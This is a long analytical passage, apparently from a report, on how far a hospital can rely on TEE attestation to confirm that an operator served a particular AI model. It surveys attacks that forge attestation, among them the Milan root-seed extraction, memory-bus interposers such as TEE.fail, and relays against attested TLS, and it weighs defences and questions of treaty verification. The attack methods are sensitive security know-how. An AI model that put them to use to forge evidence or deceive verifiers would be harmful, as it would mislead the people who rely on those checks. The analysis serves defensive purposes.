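Each of the three companies could deceive the hospital without a copy of a chip's private key, by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer and certifying it as belonging to a chip. A maker's promise not to keep copies of private keys would protect the hospital from thieves who might steal them, but the maker could still certify a false key.

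### What honesty and competence include

Asad and colleagues say that trusting AMD means believing that nobody added a backdoor during manufacture, that AMD keeps its keys safe, that the firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that the certificate service is authentic. It also means accepting the risks of legal compulsion and slow revocation.

| What the hospital assumes | What a failure would involve | Could the hospital notice? |
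|---|---|---|
| The maker issues no deliberately false endorsement | The maker certifies a key that isn't in any chip | No: the chain of certificates is valid |
| The root key hasn't leaked | A thief certifies chips that don't exist | Not from one report; perhaps if two certificates for the same chip and version have different keys |
| Nobody compels a signature | A government orders the maker to certify a false key or sign special firmware | No, and the order may forbid the maker to mention it |
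| The firmware is correct | A flaw lets B change the protected machine or forge its reports | Only after somebody reveals the flaw, and only if B can't forge evidence of the fix |
| The supply chain is clean | Somebody adds a hidden circuit or copies keys at the factory | Not from reports; a laboratory might find the circuit, but not the copying |
| Revocation is prompt | A certificate stays valid after its key has leaked | Only if the leak is public |

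An order to sign special firmware would be particularly hard to detect on AMD's chips. The attestation key depends on the firmware's version number, not its contents, and AMD can ship several releases under one number. Firmware written for a single server could therefore have the same number as the public release and produce the same key.

The hospital can sometimes check whether a machine has been patched against an ordinary firmware flaw. For example, a faulty signature check in some AMD processors could let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor's instructions. AMD released a fix, and the hospital can use the attestation report to confirm that a machine has it and refuse machines that don't.

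Some flaws undermine the attestation report itself. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a project that publishes attacks on AMD's protections, describes how a malicious operator can redirect the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the operator controls. The start-up checks pass even though critical memory protections aren't in place. The operator can then read and change the protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports, using software alone. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), published in November, covers Mior and a second attack, Skyfall, which also exposes data in SEV-SNP machines.

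Proofs about the design don't rule out such failures. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) checks a mathematical model of AMD's technology for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Das works at AMD. The model is based on AMD's specification, so checking it reveals little about mistakes in a particular chip's boot code or fuses, where the most serious failure so far occurred.

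### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Milan, sold as the EPYC 7003 series, was AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. In May 2026, Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a way to extract Milan's root seed using only software. Other researchers had extracted it in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, a method that generally requires opening the machine, and AMD doesn't promise to protect against physical attacks. The new method requires only full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. B has both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even from an operator with that access.

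The attack combines two flaws. The first, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, lets an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted program. By tampering with the decryption key, Shen and Qin made properly signed firmware decrypt into code that AMD never wrote.

In response to this weakness, AMD had stopped distributing encrypted firmware in 2021 and raised the version number. An operator can still reinstall the old firmware, because the code that loads it is permanently built into the chip and accepts old versions. But a chip running old firmware receives only the old version's value from the hash chain, so it can't sign as a newer version, and the hospital can reject its reports. Shen and Qin agree that this defence was effective against MilanLaunchy alone.

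The second flaw, BadFuse, defeats that defence. After start-up, the chip blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but it doesn't block the Secure Processor's software from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to learn the entire seed. AMD had designed error checks for these fuses that could have stopped one of the methods, but left them switched off.

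Anyone who has s₂₅₅ can compute the value for every firmware version, so Shen and Qin could forge reports for any of them, including versions that AMD hasn't released. If B extracted the seed from one of its own processors, it could forge reports on a laptop and sign receipts for summaries that a cheaper model wrote. A registry of machines wouldn't help, because the chip named in the report really would be B's.

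The usual response to a flaw is to require newer firmware, but the new version's key would come from the same seed, so B could compute it too. AMD can't replace the seed or the permanent boot code. It could revoke individual chips, but a forged report gives no sign that B has extracted the seed from its chip.

The hospital's remaining option is to refuse Milan altogether. This is practical because AMD gives each product its own root certificate. The hospital can stop accepting Milan's root, and a stolen Milan seed can't be used to forge a chain to a newer product's root. However, this would also reject every honest operator's Milan machines.

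The damage has limits. Each seed belongs to one chip, so B can't use its chip's seed to sign as another chip. Shen and Qin tested only one processor model, the EPYC 7413. AMD's next two generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. An attacker would first need another way to run code on their Secure Processors, and the experiments don't show whether the fuses holding the seed are better protected there.

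Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert didn't believe "any action is necessary on this ticket". It reasoned that an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which exploits a previously disclosed vulnerability. AMD's public notice of 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and doesn't mention BadFuse.

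The published attack needs both flaws, as AMD says. But AMD's reply makes sense only if the machine's owner wants to keep the firmware up to date, and here the owner is the suspect. The 2021 defence relied on old firmware never giving access to new keys, which BadFuse showed to be false. The initial flaw has been patched, as Asad and colleagues say, but that doesn't help a customer whose operator can undo the patch.

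AMD has done more about a less relevant threat, an attack that requires physical access. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it announced fixes from December 2025, even though it considered the attack outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist. AMD may have done less about Milan because no firmware update could repair the chip's fuses. Even then, it could have warned customers that a Milan report no longer proves which firmware is running.

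### Evidence from two makers

The hospital could depend less on AMD by asking for evidence of the same fact from two chip makers. Many AI servers already produce reports from two companies, such as Intel and Nvidia in Schambach and colleagues' system, but those reports cover different parts of the machine. Someone could therefore misstate what software ran on the CPU by forging only the Intel report.

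One way to rely less on a single chip maker is to run M on both an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and accept a summary only if both sign it. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, notes that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out both kinds of machine. In Li's pilot study, rerunning the code behind a published management paper on an Intel TDX machine cost $1.35 to $1.80 on average. Running a large language model would cost more, and the hospital would pay for every summary twice.

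It is harder to get the same text from both machines, because sampling is random and rounding can differ between them. An integer version of M, like those used in proofs of inference, would solve this if both machines used the same sampling seed. Otherwise, the second machine could only measure how typical the summary is of M's output, and it might not detect that a similar model had been used instead.

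It also matters whether the hospital requires both reports or accepts either. If it accepts either, B can choose which maker's evidence to supply. If each maker's evidence fails 1% of the time, independently, B then has a failure it can exploit almost 2% of the time, so the hospital is worse off than with one maker. Requiring both reports avoids this, but it helps little unless the makers fail independently. That is doubtful because AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so one government could compel all three.

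### Open designs and public logs

Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer Milan's protections because AMD hadn't published how they work. After AMD released part of the Secure Processor's firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found several flaws in it. An open design would let outsiders look for flaws before anyone buys the chip, and only the small part that holds the keys needs to be open. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for that part.

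Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the chip in B's rack follows it, and somebody still has to endorse the chip's key. A specification from the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes how organisations it calls PKI owners certify a device's identity keys. If the hospital required certificates from both the maker and an independent laboratory, neither could get a false key accepted on its own.

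A public log of chip certificates would make false endorsements harder to hide. Companies that certify websites already publish their certificates in such logs, and major browsers reject any that are missing. If verifiers did the same for chips, neither a thief with the root key nor a government that compelled a false endorsement could use a certificate without making it public. Auditors could then search the log for chips that the maker never produced.

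Outsiders can't currently build a complete log from AMD's certificate service. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that the service issues a certificate for a particular chip and firmware version, and that its interface has no way to list them all. AMD would have to publish the list itself. Some cloud providers might object, since they already avoid evidence that identifies individual chips.

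These remedies deal with different failures. A log wouldn't have exposed a forged Milan report, because the stolen key's certificate is genuine. A second maker's report would have given the hospital some protection, as long as B hadn't broken that maker's chip too. An open design might have revealed the unprotected fuses before AMD sold any chips, but it couldn't fix chips already sold.

### When the relying party is a foreign state

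The hospital can reasonably treat a compelled signature as a remote risk, because intelligence agencies have little reason to fake the origin of a discharge summary. The risk is greater when a government is checking whether a rival state is complying with an AI treaty and a company in that state designed the chips. The rival government could compel the signature and is also the party under suspicion, so the chip maker's endorsement is worth little more than that government's own word.

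According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an untrusted chip designer could compromise key generation, abuse its authority to sign firmware updates, put a backdoor in the design, or misstate the chip's performance. Suspicion of a backdoor has a precedent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites an account of how the US National Security Agency may have put one in cryptography from the company RSA.

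The verifying state could inspect a random sample of chips by removing their layers one at a time and scanning each. Modern chips have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding this up by working in parallel, at extra cost, and by scanning only certain parts, such as the security module. If one chip in a hundred has a hidden circuit, inspectors need to examine 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. If the whole production run has it, one chip is enough, provided the inspectors can recognise the circuit.

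However, scanning can't show whether the factory kept a copy of a chip's key, because the chip looks the same either way. The two states would therefore need to control how the keys are made, perhaps by having each chip combine random values from both states.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the use of TEEs to attest AI workloads for governance as needing further research and development, even though companies already sell TEEs for cloud security. Ansari distinguishes attacks on individual chips from attacks on the supply chain. A state's laboratory can probe or alter one chip, but doing this to thousands would cost too much. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing would affect an entire production run.

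Ansari argues that treaty hardware only needs to let inspectors detect tampering, as in nuclear inspections, not make it impossible. That standard works well against a state that might tamper with chips in its own data centres, but less well against a rival that designed the chips, because a backdoor in the original design leaves no marks of later tampering. Ansari suggests examining chips in cross-section, but inspectors would need a trusted design to compare them with.

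*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun part of the declared AI work. Both sides would need to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced vulnerabilities. Open-source processors exist, but they are much slower than leading AI chips. Creating such a data centre could take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure.

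*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would support verifiable claims about how the chips are used, and could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A quorum would prevent the maker's government from changing the rules on its own, but the states would still have to verify that the processor accepts instructions only from the quorum.

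Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. States that import chips may also refuse hardware that foreign governments can disable. Ansari regards this as a political problem that better engineering can't solve.

If the state only needs to know which model produced an output, it can avoid relying on the chip maker by requiring a proof of inference and checking it on its own computers. But a proof covers only the computation the rival chooses to present. To verify a treaty that limits training or total computing, the state also needs evidence about what the rival's other chips were doing.

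## Trust in whoever holds the machine

Even if AMD, Intel and Nvidia are honest and their root keys are safe, the hospital can't tell from an attestation report whether the machine is in B's data centre or on a workbench in a garage.

Location matters because chip makers rely on someone else to guard the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption counters some physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it. The makers don't claim to protect against someone who attaches equipment to a running machine. A data centre's guards are supposed to keep that person out, but the report contains no evidence that the machine is guarded.

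Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its cloud's protected virtual machines so that customers can compare measurements. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, anyone can run this firmware on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre.

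### Equipment for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Each uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server TEEs encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted data is also the same, so someone watching the connection between the processor and memory can see when a value repeats and can sometimes work out what it is. Intel's older SGX technology, which protects single programs, didn't have this weakness on personal computers, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

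| Attack | Server memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Took a key in under 45 minutes and forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX was protecting |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer generation | Under $1,000 | Took a key in about 15 minutes and forged SGX and TDX reports |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted data. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker bypass the processor's access rules. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says it works despite the fixes Intel and AMD made after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024.

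*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) matters most for the hospital because its attack works on the processors that run confidential AI. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and used it to extract the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server. With that key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked.

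The server was fully patched and had the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's checks can return. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with that status. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but a forger can just as easily enter the expected values.

Chuang and colleagues also ran a language-model application without any TEE and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't have to break the GPU, because a forged CPU report can be used to vouch for any GPU.

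The result for AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they didn't extract the chip's own attestation key. This still affects the hospital's receipts because they are signed with *k*, which is also a signing key in a protected machine's memory. If B extracted *k* this way, B could sign receipts for summaries that another model wrote, and the attestation report would still be genuine.

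These were laboratory demonstrations on machines the researchers controlled, and they don't show that any operator has done the same. But an operator also controls its machines, and B would need to break only one server, once, to forge reports for as long as that server's key remained valid.

### What the chip makers concede

AMD and Intel replied that such attacks are outside the scope of their products. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

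The reply is consistent with what the companies had published before. Intel acknowledges that this type of encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and doesn't protect data from being changed or replayed. An endorsement therefore shows that a key came from a genuine chip, but it can't show that the key is still secret if an untrusted person has had access to the chip.

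Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. By the makers' own account, that separation holds only if the company running the chip also keeps people with interposers away from it. This is awkward because people buy TEEs to get that separation.

Intel advises relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". The hospital can't follow this advice by reading the attestation report, which contains no information about physical protection.

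Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so updates won't solve the problem. An integrity mode in its recent Xeon processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter how memory behaves, but Intel doesn't offer it as a defence against TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic. Researchers are working on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that probing tends to destroy the key. According to the Ritual engineer, these chips are years from production.

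### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Flaws in attested TLS can also keep the hospital from knowing which machine it is connected to, even if no one touches the hardware. An ordinary TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its name with a certificate.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two attested versions of TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks what software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to a different machine running the same software, and the hospital will accept it. In an earlier presentation, Sardar (2025) distinguished diversion within a data centre from diversion to another one. Diversion to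 another data centre is more dangerous after TEE.fail, because the attacker might have physical control of the new machine.

In a relay attack, the client checks the right server's report but encrypts its data to the attacker's machine. The attacker needs a temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against relaying in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF working draft. Each puts something from the connection into the report to bind the two together. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, the researchers found an attack against all seven.

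| What binds the report to the connection | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The client's random number for TLS | — |
| The client's random number for attestation | — |
| A value that both sides derive early in the handshake | — |
| The server's public key | — |
| The attestation number and the early value | — |
| The attestation number and the server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype; Meta's updated specification |
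| The attestation number, the early value and the server's public key | A version of the draft internet standard |

In all seven, the server sends its report during the handshake, before the two sides have the final keys that will encrypt the patient's record, so the report can't contain anything derived from those keys. To fix this, Sardar and Dubeyko's group recommends attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value that only the two ends of that connection could have calculated. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes attesting to the origin of the server's fresh key for each connection, while keeping the ordinary certificate check.

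The flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data, was assigned CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding. The company Privasys has since switched to attestation after the handshake, and the Consortium's prototype is no longer under development. As of September, Sardar and Dubeyko's group still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

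The same draft compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for that ranking because WireTap and TEE.fail have none. The chip makers declared both attacks out of scope, so the missing scores don't indicate how much harm the attacks could do.

The hospital's risk from the relay attack depends on how an attacker might get the temporary key. Sardar and Dubeyko's group says the failures don't require physical access, because a key can also leak through faulty software or poor random numbers. It cites a flaw in some Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Even if a TEE protects a key from B's administrators, an attacker may be able to guess the key if the TEE generated it from such values.

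### Signing for the machine

These problems would all be smaller if the hospital could verify who holds the machine. Measuring its location from outside is difficult because, as Rezabek and colleagues note, network delays make timing inaccurate and satellite positioning needs extra hardware. The practical schemes instead have somebody sign a statement about who controls the machine or where it is.

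AMD's version uses the VLEK, the alternative attestation key for cloud providers. The provider has to register with AMD and request a key for each machine. AMD certifies that the key belongs to that provider, and the chip signs its reports with the key. A valid report therefore comes with AMD's assurance that the machine is the provider's. The scheme covers only AMD's chips and appears to be open only to cloud providers, so a hospital running its own servers couldn't use it.

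Intel lets a server's owner sign a statement that the server belongs to it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format. Each server has a platform identity that appears in the certificates accompanying its attestation reports. The owner collects these identities and lists them in the signed statement, and the verifier checks that the identity in a server's certificate matches one on the list. If a server changes hands, a factory reset gives it a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies to it.

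*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for chips from several makers. An organisation issues an ordinary digital certificate containing a chip's unique identifier, and the verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. The organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, found that each operation took 5 to 8 milliseconds. On an Intel TDX machine, the check added 5.2 milliseconds to verification. The test for Arm's chips used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

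Checking the chip's identifier against B's list stops a stranger from using a forged report. Someone who steals a key from another server can sign whatever measurements they want, but the chip maker's certificate links the key to that server's chip, which isn't on the list.

Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor helps against attacks on attested TLS. If every machine running the right software belongs to a trustworthy organisation, diverting a connection from one to another does little harm. The argument about relay attacks is weaker, because Sakurai assumes that the temporary key can leak only through a physical attack. This excludes leaks through bugs in the attested software, and the break-in at NEAR AI in November exploited such a bug.

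#### Checking the host as well as the owner

An owner's signature doesn't cover the software underneath the TEE. Rezabek and colleagues warn that with Intel's scheme alone, a malicious provider could run a modified hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, on properly endorsed hardware and try to infer secrets from how the protected machine behaves.

Their alternative, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines the TEE's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud provider has certified. In the stronger version, for servers that a customer rents whole, it works in four steps:

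1. As the server starts, its TPM records hashes of the software beneath the TEE, including the hypervisor.
2. A virtual TPM, which serves the protected machine, creates a signing key that works only if those hashes match an approved state.
3. The software in the TEE puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the free field of its attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both sets of signatures, the provider's certificate and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

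The design is meant to catch a machine in a garage that runs the TEE but forwards every request for TPM evidence to an honest server in the cloud. A different virtual TPM signs the forwarded evidence, so the evidence doesn't match the hash in the report. Rezabek and colleagues prove that the design is secure against an attacker who controls all the host's software.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge the chip's signature, but TEE.fail makes this possible on any Intel server the attacker owns. A forged report could contain the hash of a genuine cloud server's key, so the verifier should also check that the chip named in the report belongs to the provider.

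On Google's cloud, the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to sign its evidence, the Intel attestation took 0.05 seconds and the comparison took 0.2 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds, and Intel attestation on the team's own server took 1.1 seconds. The stronger version may therefore be noticeably slower.

#### A registry with witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps its own registry, in which independent organisations jointly record which chips are at which locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote. The owner doesn't have to cooperate, because human witnesses can confirm who controls the hardware. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion, which run blockchain networks or related services, announced a joint effort after TEE.fail.

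The alliance plans three levels of checking: human witnesses, checks using DCEA, and continuous monitoring of machines. The Ritual engineer's survey found only the first in operation, and it would be hard to arrange a witness for every processor across a large cloud. The survey also found no public interface for searching the registry.

| Scheme | Signed statement | Signer | Cost | Whom the hospital must now trust |
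|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | This attestation key belongs to provider P | AMD | Registration with AMD and a key request for each machine | AMD to issue keys correctly; P to guard the machines |
| Intel's POE | This platform identity belongs to owner P | P | Collecting identities, then signing and distributing statements | P's guards and inventory |
| TEE Anchor | This chip belongs to organisation P | P | 5–8 milliseconds per operation | P's guards and inventory |
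| DCEA | This host started with these measurements, on a TPM that P certified | The TPM, with P's certificate | About 0.6 seconds | P's guards and certificates; the TPM's maker |
| Proof of Cloud | This chip is at this location | The alliance | Witnesses and a majority vote | The alliance's members and witnesses; whoever guards the site |

The speed that Sakurai presents as an advantage over DCEA makes little difference to the hospital, because B's machine needs to attest only once, at start-up, when a half-second delay hardly matters. Keeping the inventory correct is much harder. Sardar and Dubeyko's group asks how a relying party would get the legitimate chip identifiers, and TEE Anchor leaves the distribution of its certificates to others. The hospital also needs a registry of organisations to know that a signing key is really B's.

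The large cloud providers differ in what they sign today. According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro provide evidence that a machine belongs to them, although the survey doesn't count Nitro as a true TEE. Google signed no such statement for its Intel and AMD virtual machines, though work on one was reportedly under way. Google certifies its virtual TPMs, but that certificate isn't tied to the Intel report without something like DCEA.

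### Back to the operator's guards

These schemes work best when the company that serves the model doesn't own the data centre. Suppose B rents its servers from a large cloud provider. B might want to swap M for a cheaper model, but its staff can't attach an interposer to the provider's machines. The provider gains nothing from B's savings and would risk its reputation by helping. Rezabek and colleagues base their design on this reasoning, treating the data centre operator as a disinterested third party.

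The hospital's position is worse if B owns the building. Under Intel's scheme or TEE Anchor, B signs the statement that the machine is B's. As with a stolen Milan seed, the list doesn't expose a forgery, because the chip named in the forged report really is B's. The hospital wanted to verify B's claim without trusting B, but it now has to trust B not to tamper with B's own servers.

Site visits by outsiders help, but they show only where the machine was that day. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre could remove an endorsed machine and it would still pass. The endorsement fails only when it expires or somebody updates the inventory. Short expiry dates reduce the risk but require more frequent inspections.

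The hospital's trust in the guards should depend on who employs them. The survey describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. An employee there would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data without anyone noticing. A small operator with one rack and two technicians may have no such obstacles, and $1,000 is little compared with what it could save by running a smaller model for a year.

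Governments can use legal orders to get past guards. The survey notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The survey also suggests that a government could compel a cloud provider to tamper with the equipment around a TEE. The number of letters is weak evidence of how often that might happen, because a demand for records is very different from an order to tamper.

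Using two operators would reduce the hospital's dependence on either one's guards. If both are asked to run M and their outputs can be compared, one honest operator is enough to expose a substitution by the other. The survey points out that a second operator weakens secrecy, however. The patient's record would then be in two buildings, and a failure at either could expose it.

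## The gap between attestation and use

Suppose that the chip maker is honest and B's guards keep everyone away from the servers. The hospital's evidence still describes B's machine at one moment, and the hospital acts on it at another. Four times matter:

- **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the software as the machine starts, at 03:00 on 1 December.
- **Signing.** The chip signs an attestation report at 14:01 on 4 December.
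- **Computation.** M writes the discharge summary at 14:02.
- **Reliance.** A doctor acts on the summary at 16:30, or a court examines it in 2036.

| Between | What can change | Would the hospital notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and signing | The software loads new code or weights, or an attacker takes over a running program | Not if the hardware measured only the start-up |
| Signing and computation | The same things | Not from a report that the chip has already signed |
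| Computation and reliance | A key leaks, the chip maker revokes a certificate, or company A withdraws that version of M | Only if it checks again before relying on the text |

If B reuses one report from start-up for every customer, that report was signed on the morning of 1 December, and the second gap grows to more than three days.

The first gap, and the easiest to overlook, is that a measurement taken at launch doesn't cover later changes. *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for protecting programs inside confidential virtual machines, notes that after launch the system may load kernel modules, start new services and map new executable code into memory. Asad and colleagues explain that the launch measurement on AMD's chips leaves out file systems that the machine mounts later and code that it downloads. The measurement also can't show a break-in like the one at NEAR AI, where the attacker took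 over approved software while it was running.

Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets into the protected machine before the chip signs the report could make the machine commit to a key that the attacker controls. The chip would then sign a genuine report, with the right measurement, for a key on the attacker's laptop. Removing the attacker from the machine wouldn't stop this, because the attacker could keep using the laptop to sign receipts for as long as the hospital accepted that report.

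### Three ways to show that a report is fresh

The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes three methods for working out when a machine produced its evidence.

With **synchronised timestamps**, the machine puts the time in the signed report, and the verifier subtracts it from the time on its own clock. The permitted difference has to allow for clocks that disagree. If the clocks may differ by 5 seconds, a verifier that wants to accept all reports up to 60 seconds old has to set the limit at 65 seconds, and will sometimes accept a report that is 70 seconds old. A bigger problem is that many TEEs have to rely on the host's clock, as Amazon's Nitro Enclaves do.

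The verifier sends a number, called a **nonce**, that comes back in the signed report. Only the verifier needs a trustworthy clock, to track when it sent each nonce. This method requires an extra exchange of messages and a record of every nonce still awaiting an answer. It also depends on the verifier comparing the numbers correctly, and a nonce flaw in Veraison, an open-source verifier, shows that this can fail.

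With **epoch identifiers**, a distributor broadcasts a new value to machines and verifiers at intervals, say every ten minutes. Each machine puts the latest value in its reports. Because broadcasts take time to arrive, a verifier usually accepts the previous value too, so a report could be almost 20 minutes old. This method suits a verifier that checks thousands of machines, because it doesn't have to store a nonce for each. But an attacker who can alter the broadcasts could keep all the machines and verifiers in one epoch indefinitely. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents that, and a transport that detects gaps exposes missing broadcasts. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying a broadcast so that the verifier accepts a report from a machine that has since been compromised.

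The machine's state may change immediately after the chip signs, whichever method the verifier uses. According to the IETF, the goal is "merely to narrow" the age of the evidence to something the recipient will accept.

The limit on age also has to allow for the time a reply takes. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, distinguishes evidence that a machine produces on a schedule from evidence that it produces on request. Scheduled evidence is older than the request, so its age includes the time spent reaching a decision. If the hospital allows ten seconds for a reply and also rejects scheduled evidence more than ten seconds old, every late reply will look like stale evidence. The hospital's staff would then investigate B's attestation when the fault was a slow server.

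### A new signature on an old measurement

A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the hospital chose the number. It doesn't show when anyone measured the software. The chip may have stored a hash at start-up and signed it days later, and AMD's chips work this way. The AMD Secure Processor completes the launch measurement once, and every later report contains the same value. One report therefore mixes information from different times:

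| Part of an AMD report | Moment it describes |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the software | Launch |
| Firmware version at launch | Launch |
| Firmware version now running | Signing |
| Protections against known flaws, in two lists | Launch in one list, signing in the other |
| Free field, with the nonce and H(*K*) | Signing |

The report that the chip signed at 14:01 on 4 December is fresh, but its measurement is 83 hours old.

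A time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem occurs when something changes between being checked and being used. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) name nonces as the common countermeasure in their literature review, *Remote Attestation*. They have in mind an infected device that repeats an answer it recorded before the infection. A nonce exposes that attack, but it does not help when honest hardware supplies the old value itself.

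The IETF's suggestion is to have the machine report how much time passed between the measurement and the signature. The verifier then checks that

(appraisal − nonce sent) + (signing − measurement) < limit

If the verifier sends its nonce at 14:00:55 and appraises the report at 14:01:10, the first bracket is 15 seconds and the second is 83 hours, so a 24-hour limit on the second would rule the report out. However, the verifier has to trust the machine to supply the second bracket honestly. The verifier also can't tell from the age whether anything went wrong during those 83 hours.

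### Recording the last change

De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, set out to detect changes made and undone between checks. In one of their examples, sensors measure a city's energy use. Malware replaces a sensor's program, sends false readings for most of the billing period, and restores the original program just before the check. The malware doesn't need to know the schedule, because it can erase itself when the verifier's request arrives.

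Measuring more often narrows the gap but uses a lot of processor time. Suppose the fastest malware can infect a device, do its work and vanish in a million processor cycles. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles on these devices. To avoid missing the malware, the device must start a new measurement after less than a million cycles of useful work. It would then spend at least 78% of its time (3.6/4.6) measuring itself.

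De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define what a better scheme has to achieve through a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a time *t*₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can run the attestation function at will.
3. At a later time *t*₁, the verifier sends a new challenge.
4. The attacker wins by returning an answer that passes for the approved program, although the program memory held something else at some moment between *t*₀ and *t*₁.

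A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with more than negligible probability. Ordinary attestation is not secure in this sense, because the attacker can change the program after *t*₀, restore it before *t*₁ and let the device report its state accurately.

RATA adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory and stores the time of the latest one in a location that software can read but not change. Any attempt to overwrite that location resets the device. The location is part of the memory that the device measures, so the authenticated answer covers it. The verifier accepts the answer only if the program is right and the last change came before *t*₀. Erasing malware is also a write, so the circuit records it and malware can't erase itself unnoticed.

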